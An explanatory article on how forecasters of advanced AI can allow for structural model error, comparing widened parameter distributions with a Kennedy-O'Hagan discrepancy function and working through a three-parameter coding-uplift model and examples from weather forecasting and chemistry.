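# Parameter inflation or an explicit discrepancy term: allowing for model error in simulation-based forecasts of advanced AI

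## How does a simulation model produce an AI forecast, and what can be wrong with it besides its parameters?

Forecasters of advanced AI try to estimate when AI systems will be able to do work such as programming or scientific research without human help, how fast the systems will improve after that, and how this will affect the economy. Many of their forecasts come from simulation models. A modeller writes equations for how computing power, software and human labour contribute to AI progress, supplies starting values, and has a computer step the equations forward in time. The numbers can be wrong, and so can the equations, because they leave out most of the world. Usually both are wrong to some degree. There is a standard way to express doubt about the numbers, but forecasters agree much less on how to deal with errors in the equations.

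### From parameters to a date

A *simulator* is a computer model that turns parameter values into a predicted path or date. A *parameter* is a number that the equations need and the modeller has to supply, such as the yearly growth of computing power. A small example is the simulator in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which Thomas Kwa wrote for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Kwa wanted the date at which AI can do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development (R&D). The model has two equations:

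S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f = σ( v · (log(C · S) − log E) )

S is software efficiency, C is computing power (compute), L is the amount of human labour, and f is the fraction of R&D tasks that AI can do. S′ is the speed at which S grows. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so as f rises, each remaining task gets more labour, L/(1 − f). The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute help, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The fraction f rises along this curve as C · S, which forecasters call *effective compute*, grows. It passes one half when C · S reaches E, and v sets how steeply it rises. Better software raises f, and a higher f speeds up software progress, which creates a feedback loop.

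Kwa describes the parameter values as basically educated guesses and gives each one a range. For β the range is 0.3 to 1, and for f in January 2026 it is 0.25 to 0.5. The probability distribution over each range is a triangle that peaks inside the range and falls to zero at the ends. In a Monte Carlo run, the computer draws a value for every parameter, runs the equations forward, records the date at which f passes 99%, and repeats the process with fresh draws. The collected dates are the forecast, and for this model their median is in 2032. The forecast's *spread* is the interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the dates.

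The draws change only the parameter values. In Kwa's model, f approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no simulated future contains an AI that does all the work, however many are drawn. Kwa chose that shape deliberately, as a conservative assumption. In the larger model Kwa started from, the curve levels off at 105% by default, so coding is fully automated at a definite level of capability.

### Timeline, takeoff and economic models

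Timeline models forecast the date of a milestone. One is the larger model just mentioned, the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, maintains. METR counts 33 parameters in it, against eight in Kwa's. Its inputs are those parameters and projections of compute and human labour. As in Kwa's model, an S-shaped curve relates the share of coding tasks that AI can do to effective compute. The model combines human and AI coding labour, factors in the compute available for experiments, and multiplies the result by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The product drives software efficiency, which raises effective compute and so the share of coding tasks AI can do. The main output is the date of the *Automated Coder* (AC), an AI that codes well enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose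 AI for coding. To get that date, the modellers must specify how much effective compute an AC needs. They originally inferred this from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. In August 2026 they added two other measures: the revenue of the leading AI company, and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers.

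Takeoff models estimate how quickly AI could move from one level of automation to another. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model estimates when AI could automate all cognitive labour, and how much earlier it could automate 20% of it. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three production functions, which are formulas that turn inputs into output. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes in capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation and a general productivity factor. The output of one time step determines the capital, compute and automation available in the next, while labour and productivity follow paths that the modeller sets beforehand. The formulas have constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which means that a single number sets how easily a plentiful input can replace a scarce one. Epoch AI, a research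 organisation that studies trends in AI, wrote the code, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 samples of the parameters. In the samples where full automation came before 2100, the published medians were 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for the takeoff. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the same equations give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

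The AI Futures Model also simulates progress beyond AC, first to the *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), AI that would let a company do without all its human AI researchers, and then to superintelligence. So "timeline" and "takeoff" refer to two questions that one program can be used to answer.

Economic models extend the calculation to output and investment. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a simulator with three modules. The AI development module converts dollars of investment into effective compute. The automation module converts effective compute into the share of labour tasks that AI can do and the amount of AI labour available for each. The third module, a fairly standard growth model, converts automation into economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. The program solves for the savings and investment that an ideal planner would choose to maximise the present value of consumption,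 and shows users the resulting paths of output, consumption, investment and automation.

GATE has an optional "uncertainty" setting that makes investors in the simulated economy unsure how much compute automation will require. They revise their beliefs as results come in. The setting does not allow for errors in GATE's own equations.

### Four sources of error

Engineers and climate scientists have worked with imperfect simulators for much longer than AI forecasters have. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, reviews their methods and starts from a simple decomposition:

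truth(x) = f(x, θ*) + δ(x)

Here f is the simulator (not Kwa's fraction f), x is the situation or time for which one wants a prediction, θ* denotes the true parameter values, and δ is the remaining gap. The total error of an actual run is roughly the sum of structural, parametric and numerical errors, with measurement error added to that.

*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about which values to feed into a simulator, assuming its equations are correct. Kwa's range for β is an example, and evidence about how fast research gets harder would narrow it.

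*Structural error*, which statisticians also call model inadequacy, is the gap between reality and the simulator that remains at the best parameter values. It is Smyl's δ, and a better estimate of β does not remove it. In a physical simulation, it might come from a missing force or a wrong law for a material. In an AI forecast, it might come from a bottleneck that the equations leave out.

Numerical error arises because a computer advances the simulation in finite steps and rounds its results. Kwa also cuts off the simulated paths at 99.9999% automation to keep the arithmetic stable. Random sampling adds further error. The share of runs that fall before the median date is uncertain by about half a percentage point with 10,000 draws, and would be uncertain by about eight points with 40, the number of paths that Kwa plots. Numerical error is rarely the reason an AI forecast is wrong, because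 more computing reduces it and takes little time for models this small.

Observation error is error in the measurements modellers use to set their parameters. Estimates of coding uplift show how large it can be. A METR study found that AI sped up programmers by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR suspected this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average factor of 4. The two groups of programmers differ, but forecasters have used both results as evidence about the same number.

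Real errors do not always fit one category. To make simulation easier, the AI Futures Model used to assume that the present rate of progress equalled the rate human researchers would have achieved without AI. The AI Futures Project removed this shortcut in August 2026 because AI had begun to speed up research noticeably, so a computational simplification had become a false assumption about the world and made the predicted dates too early. Smyl warns more generally that structural, parametric and numerical effects can be partly confounded, and that data can identify only certain combinations of them.

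### Approximations that the modellers know about

Some structural errors are already known. The AI Futures Model treats research taste as a single quantity, so an AI that gets better at judging one part of research gets better at judging every part. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, derives a new model from the project's work and splits that quantity in two. "Transfer" is the share of a gain in a small experiment that survives at full scale, which developers can measure and train for. "Validity" is how well the measured gain reflects real value, which is hard to check. In the original model, taste improves by 3 standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace. The new model keeps that rate for transfer but lets validity improve by only 0.5. AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks then arrives in February 2029. With a rate of 3 for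 both skills, it arrives in June 2027, close to the original model's July 2027.

The 0.5 is an assumption, so February 2029 is weak evidence about the real date. The 20-month gap does show how much treating research judgement as one skill can change the forecast. A Monte Carlo run of the one-skill model has no draw in which the two skills differ.

The AI Futures Model has no separate equation for training data and instead treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, notes in the AI Futures Project's August post that data could limit AI progress more or less than this assumption implies, and guesses that modeling it properly would make the forecast dates somewhat later. The model also leaves out the automation of hardware R&D, so AI in the model never helps design better chips. Brendan Halstead, another author, thinks that including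 this would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. The two omissions affect different parts of the forecast and bias it in opposite directions, so shifting all the dates by the same amount would not correct both.

Davidson's model and GATE both include hardware research but omit other factors. GATE has no input for the quantity or quality of data, and it reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension. Its list of labour tasks is fixed, although new tasks could appear as AI takes over old ones. It also omits productivity growth from sources other than AI.

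Modellers can correct an omission once they notice it. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time a company needs to train a new AI system with its software improvements. Its developers then added the training run, which made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower. They say there may be similar omissions they have not thought of yet. These are harder to address than the known omissions, because modellers cannot write an equation for a process they have not thought of.

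The simpler model leaves out research taste, time horizons and full automation, and it combines labour and compute by a different formula. METR lists seven differences between it and the AI Futures Model. The simpler model still forecasts very extensive automation in the early 2030s, and Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification.

The agreement is some evidence, but less than two independent forecasts would provide, because Kwa took parameter values partly from other timeline models. Neither model includes feedback from the wider economy to AI progress, so comparing them cannot reveal an error caused by that omission. Kwa also points to a weakness of the larger model as it stood in early 2026. One of its parameters sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and plausible changes to that parameter could move AC from 2028 to 2049. The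 modellers had represented their doubt about the shape of the curve as a parameter and sampled it in the Monte Carlo run, which works only for doubts that somebody has already identified.

### A forecast with three parameters

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published a much smaller model alongside their large one. They consider the smaller one the best simple model for predicting when AC will arrive, and anyone can work through it by hand.

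Write u for coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so u − 1 measures the gain. The model has this gain double every d months:

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

The parameters are the uplift today (u₀), the doubling time (d) and the uplift that corresponds to AC. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2x, 5 months and 20x.

None of these figures is a clean measurement. The 2x lies between the results of the METR study and the Anthropic survey, and takes account of researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI R&D labour as a whole. Kokotajlo based the doubling time on surveys of Anthropic's staff in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x within seven months. The gain above 1x therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled every two months. The later figure came from users of an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for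 this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the trend was slower. Some of the rise may also come from differences between the surveys, because the 1.25x is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4x is a geometric mean. For the 20x, the full AI Futures Model implies 32x in its median case, and its developers expect the true value to be a little lower.

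Today's gain is 2 − 1 = 1, and AC requires a gain of 20 − 1 = 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months at 5 months each. Uplift reaches 3x after 5 months, 5x after 10, 9x after 15 and 17x after 20. Counting from the middle of August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028.

On a logarithmic scale the path becomes a straight line. With x = log₂(u − 1), the model reads

x(t) = x₀ + t/d

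where x₀ = log₂ 1 = 0 is today's position and the line has to reach x = 4.25. The waiting time is d multiplied by the distance still to cover. This makes it easy to see what a different value for one parameter does while the others stay put:

| Value changed | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21.2 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.25 | 14.9 | November 2027 |
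| Uplift at AC 32x | 4.95 | 24.8 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today 4x | 2.66 | 13.3 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today 1.04x | 8.89 | 44.5 | April 2030 |

Every row of the table assumes a straight line, which the authors do not believe is accurate. In their full model, the doubling time gets shorter as AI approaches AC, because the S-shaped curve for automation has a ceiling above 100%. Halstead mentions a possible bend the other way, in which uplift could slow down if AI's reliability and alignment improve more slowly than its technical skill and become the bottleneck.

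Even if all three of Kokotajlo's values are exactly right today, the forecast of May 2028 can be off by months if the doubling time changes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, AC arrives after 18 months, in February 2028, three months earlier than forecast. If each takes 10% longer, AC arrives after 25 months, in September 2028, four months later than forecast.

A forecaster who admits this needs a wider distribution than the evidence on the parameters alone would give, and there are two places to put the extra width. *Parameter inflation* keeps the line straight and widens the distributions of the parameters, d for instance, beyond what the evidence on them warrants, so that the spread of dates also covers a possible bend. Smyl would class this as an implicit treatment of model error. An explicit treatment leaves the distribution of d where the evidence puts it and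 adds an unknown function to the line:

x(t) = x₀ + t/d + δ(t)

Here δ is a *discrepancy function* with its own probability distribution. Statisticians often include such a term when they calibrate computer models, which means learning the parameters by comparing output with observations. This approach follows a 2001 paper by Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan.

When AI progress did not match their model's predictions in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, saying that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They looked for the fault in both the parameter values and the modelling but reached no firm conclusion. If a forecaster knows that the equations are approximations, should the extra uncertainty go into the parameters or into a separate term?

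## What does widening the parameter distributions do to a forecast?

Parameter inflation adds the extra uncertainty to a parameter the model already has. In the three-parameter model of coding uplift, the waiting time for AC is 4.25 · d, where d is the doubling time, so a distribution for d gives a distribution of dates. Here d is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. It is therefore never negative, and it is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. The median stays at Kokotajlo's 5 months.

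Suppose the evidence on d justifies a standard deviation of 0.3 for its logarithm. The 80% interval for d is then 3.4 to 7.3 months, and the interval for AC is about 14 to 31 months after August 2026, or October 2027 to March 2029. A forecaster who suspects that the trend will bend doubles the standard deviation to 0.6. The interval for d widens to 2.3 to 10.8 months, and the interval for AC widens to 10 to 46 months, or June 2027 to June 2030.

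The chance that AC arrives within m months is

P(T ≤ m) = Φ( ln(m / 21.2) / s )

where T is the waiting time, s is the standard deviation of ln d, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| AC arrives within | s = 0.3 | s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3% | 17% |
| 18 months | 29% | 39% |
| 24 months | 66% | 58% |
| 36 months | 96% | 81% |
| 60 months | over 99.9% | 96% |

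Widening raises the probability that AC arrives by any given date before the median of 21 months, and lowers it for any date after the median. The probability of AC within a year rises almost sixfold, while the probability of AC within three years falls. Whether a wider distribution is more cautious therefore depends on which date a government is asking about.

The median does not change because the forecaster widened one parameter evenly on both sides, and a longer doubling time always means a later date. The mean moves from 22 to 25 months. With several uncertain parameters, the median can also move. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, multiplies conditional probabilities to estimate the risk from AI, and finds that uncertainty about them shifts the distribution of results towards low risk. For example, if each of three steps has a probability of exactly 50%, the product is 12.5%. If each probability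 is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the product falls below 12.5% in seven of the eight combinations, although the average over all eight is still 12.5%.

### Related ways to add width

Implicit treatments, as Smyl calls them, account for model error in the description of uncertainty and leave the governing equations unchanged. Widening a parameter's distribution is one such treatment. Smyl gives another, inflating the variance of the observations, as a classic example.

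Inflating the observation variance widens the parameter distributions through calibration. A Bayesian modeller multiplies a prior distribution for the parameters by the likelihood, which measures how well each parameter value explains the data, and rescales the result to get the posterior distribution. If the modeller treats the measurements as noisier than they are, a poor fit counts for less against a parameter value, so more values remain plausible and the posterior widens. Pernot (2016), in *The parameters uncertainty inflation fallacy*, calls this the indirect form of parameter inflation. In the direct form, the modeller adjusts the spread of the parameters themselves, as in the example with d.

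Pernot fitted a two-parameter model of argon to 41 viscosity measurements, but the model could not match them within their error bars. Multiplying the variance of the measurements by about 129 raised the uncertainty of one parameter from 0.4 to 5 kelvin. The average predicted uncertainty was then 0.13 micropascal-seconds, slightly more than the model's typical error of 0.10.

Tempering weakens the data in another way, by raising the likelihood to a power below 1. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, write the resulting posterior as

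π_τ(θ | y) ∝ π(θ) · f(y | θ)^τ

where π(θ) is the prior, f(y | θ) is the likelihood of the data y, and τ is the power. At τ = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian calibration, and at τ = 0 the data have no influence. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with known variance σ², the likelihood of a misfit r is proportional to exp(−r² / 2σ²). Raising it to the power τ gives exp(−r² / (2σ²/τ)), so a power of one quarter has the same effect on the parameters as quadrupling the variance. Smyl does not classify tempering, but it leaves the simulator's equations alone and so fits the definition of an implicit treatment.

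The *Bayesian approximation error* method suits a modeller who has a detailed simulator that is too slow for routine use and a fast approximation to it. Smyl, who classes the method as implicit, writes their outputs as y_H(θ) and y_L(θ). The modeller runs both on the same sample of parameter values and records the differences, e(θ) = y_H(θ) − y_L(θ). These have a mean μ_e and a covariance Γ_e, which extends the idea of variance to several outputs at once. For observations z with measurement noise of covariance Γ_ε, the fast simulator then gives

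z ≈ y_L(θ) + η, with η ~ N(μ_e, Γ_ε + Γ_e)

where N(μ, Γ) is a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance Γ. The shifted mean corrects the average error of the approximation, and the enlarged covariance allows for the rest. Schneider and Helin (2026), in *Optimal approximation error approach in Bayesian inverse problems*, prove that the usual way of setting the two gives the best approximation to the likelihood, averaged over the prior. It does not always give the best posterior. They therefore choose the mean and covariance to minimise the expected error in the posterior, which improved accuracy in a tomography problem and a fluid-flow problem.

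An AI forecaster could treat the AI Futures Model as the detailed simulator and the three-parameter model as the approximation. Paired runs would measure how much the forecast date changes because the doubling time shortens in the larger model. They would not reveal faults that both models share, such as the omission of automated hardware research. *Incorporating Posterior-Informed Approximation Errors into a Hierarchical Framework* (2018) points out that the method usually deals with the difference between two models, whereas Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy is the difference between a model and reality.

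Weather forecasters add width while the simulation is running. They run an ensemble, a set of simulations that start from slightly different states, and use its spread as a measure of uncertainty. When new observations arrive, a method such as the ensemble Kalman filter combines them with the forecast, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If the ensemble is too narrow, the observations get too little weight and the forecast can drift away from the real weather. Forecasters can prevent this with *process noise*, a random shock ξ at every step:

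x_{k+1} = M(x_k) + ξ_k, with ξ_k ~ N(0, Q)

Here x_k is the state of the atmosphere at step k, M is the simulator that moves it forward, and Q sets the size of the shocks. In the AI example, fixing d at 5 months and adding a monthly shock with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings gives an 80% interval close to the 14 to 31 months above. Uplift can now stall or fall for a month or two, but shocks in opposite directions cancel out over time, so only about 1% of paths show no net gain after a year.

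Another method is *ensemble inflation*. *Accounting for model error due to unresolved scales within ensemble Kalman filtering* (2014) describes inflation, together with localization, as the standard way to allow for model error in most ensemble systems. Multiplicative inflation enlarges the ensemble's existing spread by a factor, and additive inflation adds random noise to the ensemble. According to *A multi-model ensemble Kalman filter for data assimilation and forecasting* (2022), additive inflation generally works better for model error, because multiplicative inflation assumes that this error has the same structure as errors in the starting state. Raanes, Bocquet and Carrassi (2018), in *Adaptive covariance inflation in the ensemble Kalman filter by Gaussian scale mixtures*, studied ways to estimate the inflation factor as the forecasts proceed. In tests on a simplified model, their own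 method was systematically but only moderately more accurate than existing ones. Smyl classes process noise and ensemble inflation as implicit methods.

### The case for inflation

*A critical review of statistical calibration/prediction models* (2016) gives the basic reason for all these methods, which is that the uncertainty of a model's predictions has to be large enough to cover any inadequacy that modellers cannot correct. Parameter inflation is the easiest way to do this, because the forecaster changes one number in an existing Monte Carlo run and needs no new equations. Readers can see how wide the distribution of d is and work out the consequences themselves.

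Widening the distributions also needs no record of past errors. Kersting and Kohler (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models*, review methods for correcting an imperfect computer model, all of which use observed outcomes of the real system. In one of their examples, engineers dropped a suspension system 100 times and measured how far it compressed. In another, they had ten finished vibration dampers to measure. Nobody has yet observed the arrival of an AC, so forecasters have no errors in AC dates to learn a correction from.

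Pernot considers transferability the main advantage of widening parameters. A correction fitted to one output does not apply to others, but a widened parameter affects everything the simulator calculates from it. A wider d changes the forecasts of both next year's uplift and the date of AC.

Every path also still follows the model's rules. No draw of the parameters can push the share of automated tasks in Kwa's model above 1, but adding a bell-shaped error to that share could.

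From 1998, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) randomly perturbed the combined effect of processes such as convection and radiation in its forecasting system. This made the forecasts more skilful, but the perturbed simulations did not conserve moisture. Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts*, found that the imbalance was in places nearly as large as the rainfall. Partly for this reason, ECMWF switched in November 2024 to perturbing 27 uncertain elements inside the formulas for the individual processes, such as the rate at which rain evaporates. The moisture budget then balanced about as well as in an unperturbed forecast. Forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground improved, while some forecasts of tropical winds became 1 to 2% worse.

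ECMWF adjusted its distributions several times to get the right spread, and the spread of surface winds was still too large. Its *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* describes a revision to reduce it, and its *Detailed model description* dates the first real-time forecasts with the new version to 13 May 2026. A weather centre can compare its spread with the actual weather every day, but someone forecasting advanced AI who widens d from 0.3 to 0.6 has to choose the 0.6 by judgement because no such check is available.

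### Futures that no parameter value produces

Suppose uplift follows the 5-month trend for ten months, reaches 5x, and then stays there for years because AI systems remain too unreliable to work alone. The model can't reproduce this plateau with any doubling time d, because its trend is a straight line. A d of 5 months fits the first ten months and then overshoots, while a very long d is too slow from the start.

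Extreme values of d can still put some probability on a late AC. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the chance that AC takes more than ten years is 0.2%. Raising that chance to 10% requires a standard deviation of 1.35. Because the distribution is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, this also gives a 10% chance of AC within four months, with uplift gains doubling at least every 27 days. A skewed distribution avoids this added chance of an early AC, but its slow paths still lack the ten months of rapid progress.

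Chemists have had the same problem with real data. Simm, Proppe and Reiher (2017), in *Error Assessment of Computational Models in Chemistry*, report that they could make a standard quantum-chemical method reproduce any single energy in a set of large molecules exactly by adjusting its parameters. No one setting was equally accurate for all the energies, so a distribution over the settings contains a good one for each molecule but none that is right for the whole set.

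The equations also determine when the added width appears. In x(t) = x₀ + t/d, changing d has no effect at t = 0 and a growing effect after that. Even with the standard deviation at 0.6, the 80% interval for uplift one month ahead is only 2.07x to 2.35x, although today's measurements range from 1.04x to 4x. Also widening the distribution of today's uplift would add the same width on the logarithmic scale at every date.

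Pernot shows how misleading the resulting intervals can be. The model predicted 2,279 molecular vibration frequencies by multiplying each calculated frequency by the same scale factor. Inflating the uncertainty of that factor made the width of the intervals proportional to frequency, but the real errors were about the same size at all frequencies. The 95% intervals were therefore too narrow at low frequencies and too wide at high ones, and they contained 82% of the data. Adding a separate random error of constant size gave intervals that matched the errors better.

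An average can hide this kind of failure. In another of Pernot's examples, on the heat released or absorbed when solids form, 95% intervals from a published method contained the true value in 93% of cases. All the misses were above a certain heat, and below it the intervals were too wide. An AI forecast could similarly have a spread that is reasonable for the date of AC but far too narrow for uplift next spring.

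Inflation also makes it harder to see how well modellers know the parameter. In the vibration example, the data determined the scale factor to within 0.0004, but the inflated uncertainty was 0.020, about 50 times as large. Someone who saw only the larger figure might decide to measure the factor more precisely, which would barely improve the predictions. Similarly, a reader who sees a doubling time of 2.3 to 10.8 months cannot tell how much a better survey of programmers could narrow that range.

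### New data narrow the forecast again

If a forecaster widens a parameter distribution by hand, refitting the model to new data narrows it again. Suppose the forecaster starts with the inflated standard deviation of 0.6 for ln d, then measures uplift every month for a year. Each measurement is typically off by half a doubling, and together they imply a doubling time of 5 months. If the forecaster treats the straight line's starting point as known and refits the line without an error term, the standard deviation of ln d drops to about 0.10. An initial standard deviation of 0.3 would have led to almost the same value. The 80% interval for AC, still counted from August 2026, shrinks from 10–46 months to 19–24.

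A year of steady growth is good evidence about the doubling time during that year, but much weaker evidence that growth will not level off later. Yet the refitted forecast has lost nearly all the width that was supposed to allow for levelling off. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) states the general problem that model errors, unlike parametric ones, do not decrease as the reference data grow.

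Tempering slows the narrowing. With a power of 0.1, the twelve measurements count as 1.2, and the standard deviation ends at about 0.28. Taking four measurements a month instead of one would reduce it to 0.15, so a fixed power only delays the excessive narrowing. *Multivariate Bayesian P-spline estimation of spectral density matrices* (2026), a study of noise in the planned gravitational-wave detector LISA, needed no tempering for its small test datasets. On the LISA data, which were 100 to 1,000 times larger, the ordinary posterior became too narrow.

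McLatchie and colleagues prove that in moderate to large samples the choice of power makes almost no difference to predictions, and conclude that tempering alone cannot fix the miscalibration of a wrong model. Tempering can help in small samples, which are usual in AI forecasting, but small samples provide little information about which power is right. When they used cross-validation to select the power in small simulated datasets, the result was mostly one of the extremes, which ignore either the data or the prior.

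Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, counter the narrowing by conditioning on the data being close to what was observed, rather than exactly equal to it. This gives approximately a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power that depends on the sample size (*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, 2026). The distribution then doesn't narrow to a single value, however much data arrives. The modeller still has to choose how close the data must be, and each path is still a straight line.

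## How does the Kennedy-O'Hagan method add a discrepancy function?

A straight-line model can produce a curve only if the forecaster adds something to it. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) add an unknown discrepancy function to the simulator's output and estimate both the function and the simulator's parameters from the same observations. Sung and Tuo, in *A review on computer model calibration*, count this among the most widely adopted approaches to calibration.

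Before Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, modellers usually adjusted the parameters until the output fitted the data, then made predictions as if the fitted values were certain. Kennedy and O'Hagan wanted to allow for the uncertainty that remains about the parameters after fitting, and to correct the simulator wherever its output differs from the data even at the best-fitting values.

### Six sources of uncertainty

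Besides parameter uncertainty, model inadequacy and observation error, Kennedy and O'Hagan list residual variability, parametric variability and code uncertainty.

*Residual variability* is variation in the real process that remains when every condition in the model stays the same. Two AI companies with equal compute and staff could reach AC months apart, through luck or through differences that the model leaves out. Kennedy and O'Hagan therefore define model inadequacy as the difference between the mean of the real process and the simulator's output at the true parameter values.

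*Parametric variability* arises when the modeller deliberately leaves some conditions unspecified. A safety planner who wants to know how far radioactive material would spread from a plant on an unspecified day has to let the wind vary in the calculation. Similarly, an AI forecaster who wants one distribution of dates, whatever governments decide about chip exports, has to let the growth of compute vary.

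*Code uncertainty* is doubt about what the simulator would output for inputs that nobody has run. It matters when a single run takes hours, but AI forecasting models are fast enough to run thousands of times, so their users can mostly ignore it.

### The equation

Kennedy and O'Hagan write each observation as a sum:

z_i = ρ · η(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) + ε_i

- z_i is the i-th observation of the real process.
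- η is the simulator, which Smyl writes as f.
- x_i stands for the *variable inputs*, the conditions that the modeller knows for each observation, such as its time or place.
- θ stands for the *calibration parameters*, which are unknown and have the same values for all the observations.
- ρ is an unknown constant that scales the simulator's output up or down.
- δ is the discrepancy function. It depends on x alone, because it describes the gap that remains at the true θ.
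- ε_i is a random error, independent for each observation, from a bell curve with mean zero and variance λ.

*Bayesian calibration of computer models* (Vaidyanathan, 2014) illustrates the two kinds of input with a simulator that predicts the concentration of a drug in the blood. The size of the tablets and how often the patient takes them are variable inputs. The rates at which the drug moves between parts of the body are calibration parameters, which experimenters learn by measuring blood and urine.

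In this equation, parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about θ, code uncertainty is uncertainty about η itself, and δ represents model inadequacy. The error ε combines residual variability with observation error because modellers can seldom separate the two from data. Parametric variability arises when the modeller averages the predictions over a range of x.

Most later work sets ρ to 1, according to Sung and Tuo. Loeppky, Bingham and Welch (2006), in *Computer Model Calibration or Tuning in Practice*, also drop it, because it seemed unimportant in the applications they had met. For the three-parameter model of coding uplift, the variable input is time and the equation becomes

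observed doublings at time t_i = x₀ + t_i/d + δ(t_i) + ε_i

### A probability distribution over functions

A Bayesian modeller needs a prior for δ, as for any other unknown, and this prior has to cover whole functions. Kennedy and O'Hagan use a Gaussian process. O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, explains it as an extension of the bell curve from numbers to functions. The value of the function at each point has a bell-shaped distribution, and values at neighbouring points tend to be close together. A common formula for how closely they move together is

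Cov(δ(t), δ(t′)) = σ² · exp( −((t − t′)/ℓ)² )

where σ is the typical size of the discrepancy and ℓ is the length scale. If ℓ is 12 months, the values of δ at two dates six months apart have a correlation of 0.78. For dates a year apart the correlation is 0.37, and for dates two years apart it is 0.02. A short length scale produces functions that wiggle, and a long one produces slow bends. With several variable inputs, each can have a length scale of its own.

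The modeller must also choose a mean for the process, which is what they expect δ to be before seeing any data. Kennedy and O'Hagan allow the mean to be a formula with unknown coefficients, but in practice they choose an unknown constant. A modeller who has no idea whether the simulator errs high or low can set the mean to zero.

If the simulator is slow, the modeller also represents η with a Gaussian process. The modeller runs the simulator at a few well-spaced inputs and fits the process to the results. The fitted process, called an *emulator*, predicts the output at other inputs with a margin of error. O'Hagan gives the example of the function x + 3 sin(x/2), with x drawn from a bell curve. An emulator built from three runs estimated the average output with a standard deviation of 0.051, and plain Monte Carlo would need about 500 runs to match that precision.

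### Learning the parameters and the discrepancy

Suppose the simulator is fast, ρ is 1 and δ has mean zero. For any trial value of θ, the modeller can compute the residuals r_i = z_i − η(x_i, θ). According to the equation, each residual is the sum of δ(x_i) and ε_i. The residuals therefore have a joint bell-shaped distribution with a covariance matrix V. Its diagonal entries are σ² + λ, and the others are the covariances of δ between pairs of points. With σ, ℓ and λ fixed, the likelihood of θ is proportional to

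exp( −½ · rᵀ V⁻¹ r )

Ordinary least squares uses only the sum of the squared residuals, whereas the penalty rᵀV⁻¹r also depends on their pattern. Take two observations with σ² = 1 and λ = 0.1, at points where the values of δ have a correlation of 0.9. If the simulator is too low by 1 at both points, the penalty is 1. If it is too low by 1 at one point and too high by 1 at the other, the penalty is 10, although the squared residuals are the same. A smooth δ easily produces two misses in the same direction, but opposite misses at such close points have to come mostly from noise. A value of θ that leaves a smooth misfit therefore stays plausible.

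The modeller then multiplies the likelihood by the priors. In a fully Bayesian analysis, σ, ℓ and λ also have priors, and the modeller samples all the unknowns together by Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method is a random walk that visits values in proportion to their posterior probability. Sung and Tuo warn that this can become intractable when there are many observations and simulator runs.

Kennedy and O'Hagan instead work in stages, as Vaidyanathan describes. They first integrate out the unknown coefficients of the means. They then estimate the emulator's settings from the simulator runs alone and hold these fixed while they use the real observations to estimate ρ, λ and the settings of δ. With all of these fixed, they compute the posterior distribution of θ. Working in stages takes much less computing, but it treats the estimates of σ and ℓ as exact. With few observations these estimates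 can be poor, and the predictions then look more certain than they should.

To predict the real process at a new point x, the modeller adds an estimate of the discrepancy to the simulator's output:

expected value = η(x, θ) + c(x)ᵀ V⁻¹ r

variance = σ² − c(x)ᵀ V⁻¹ c(x)

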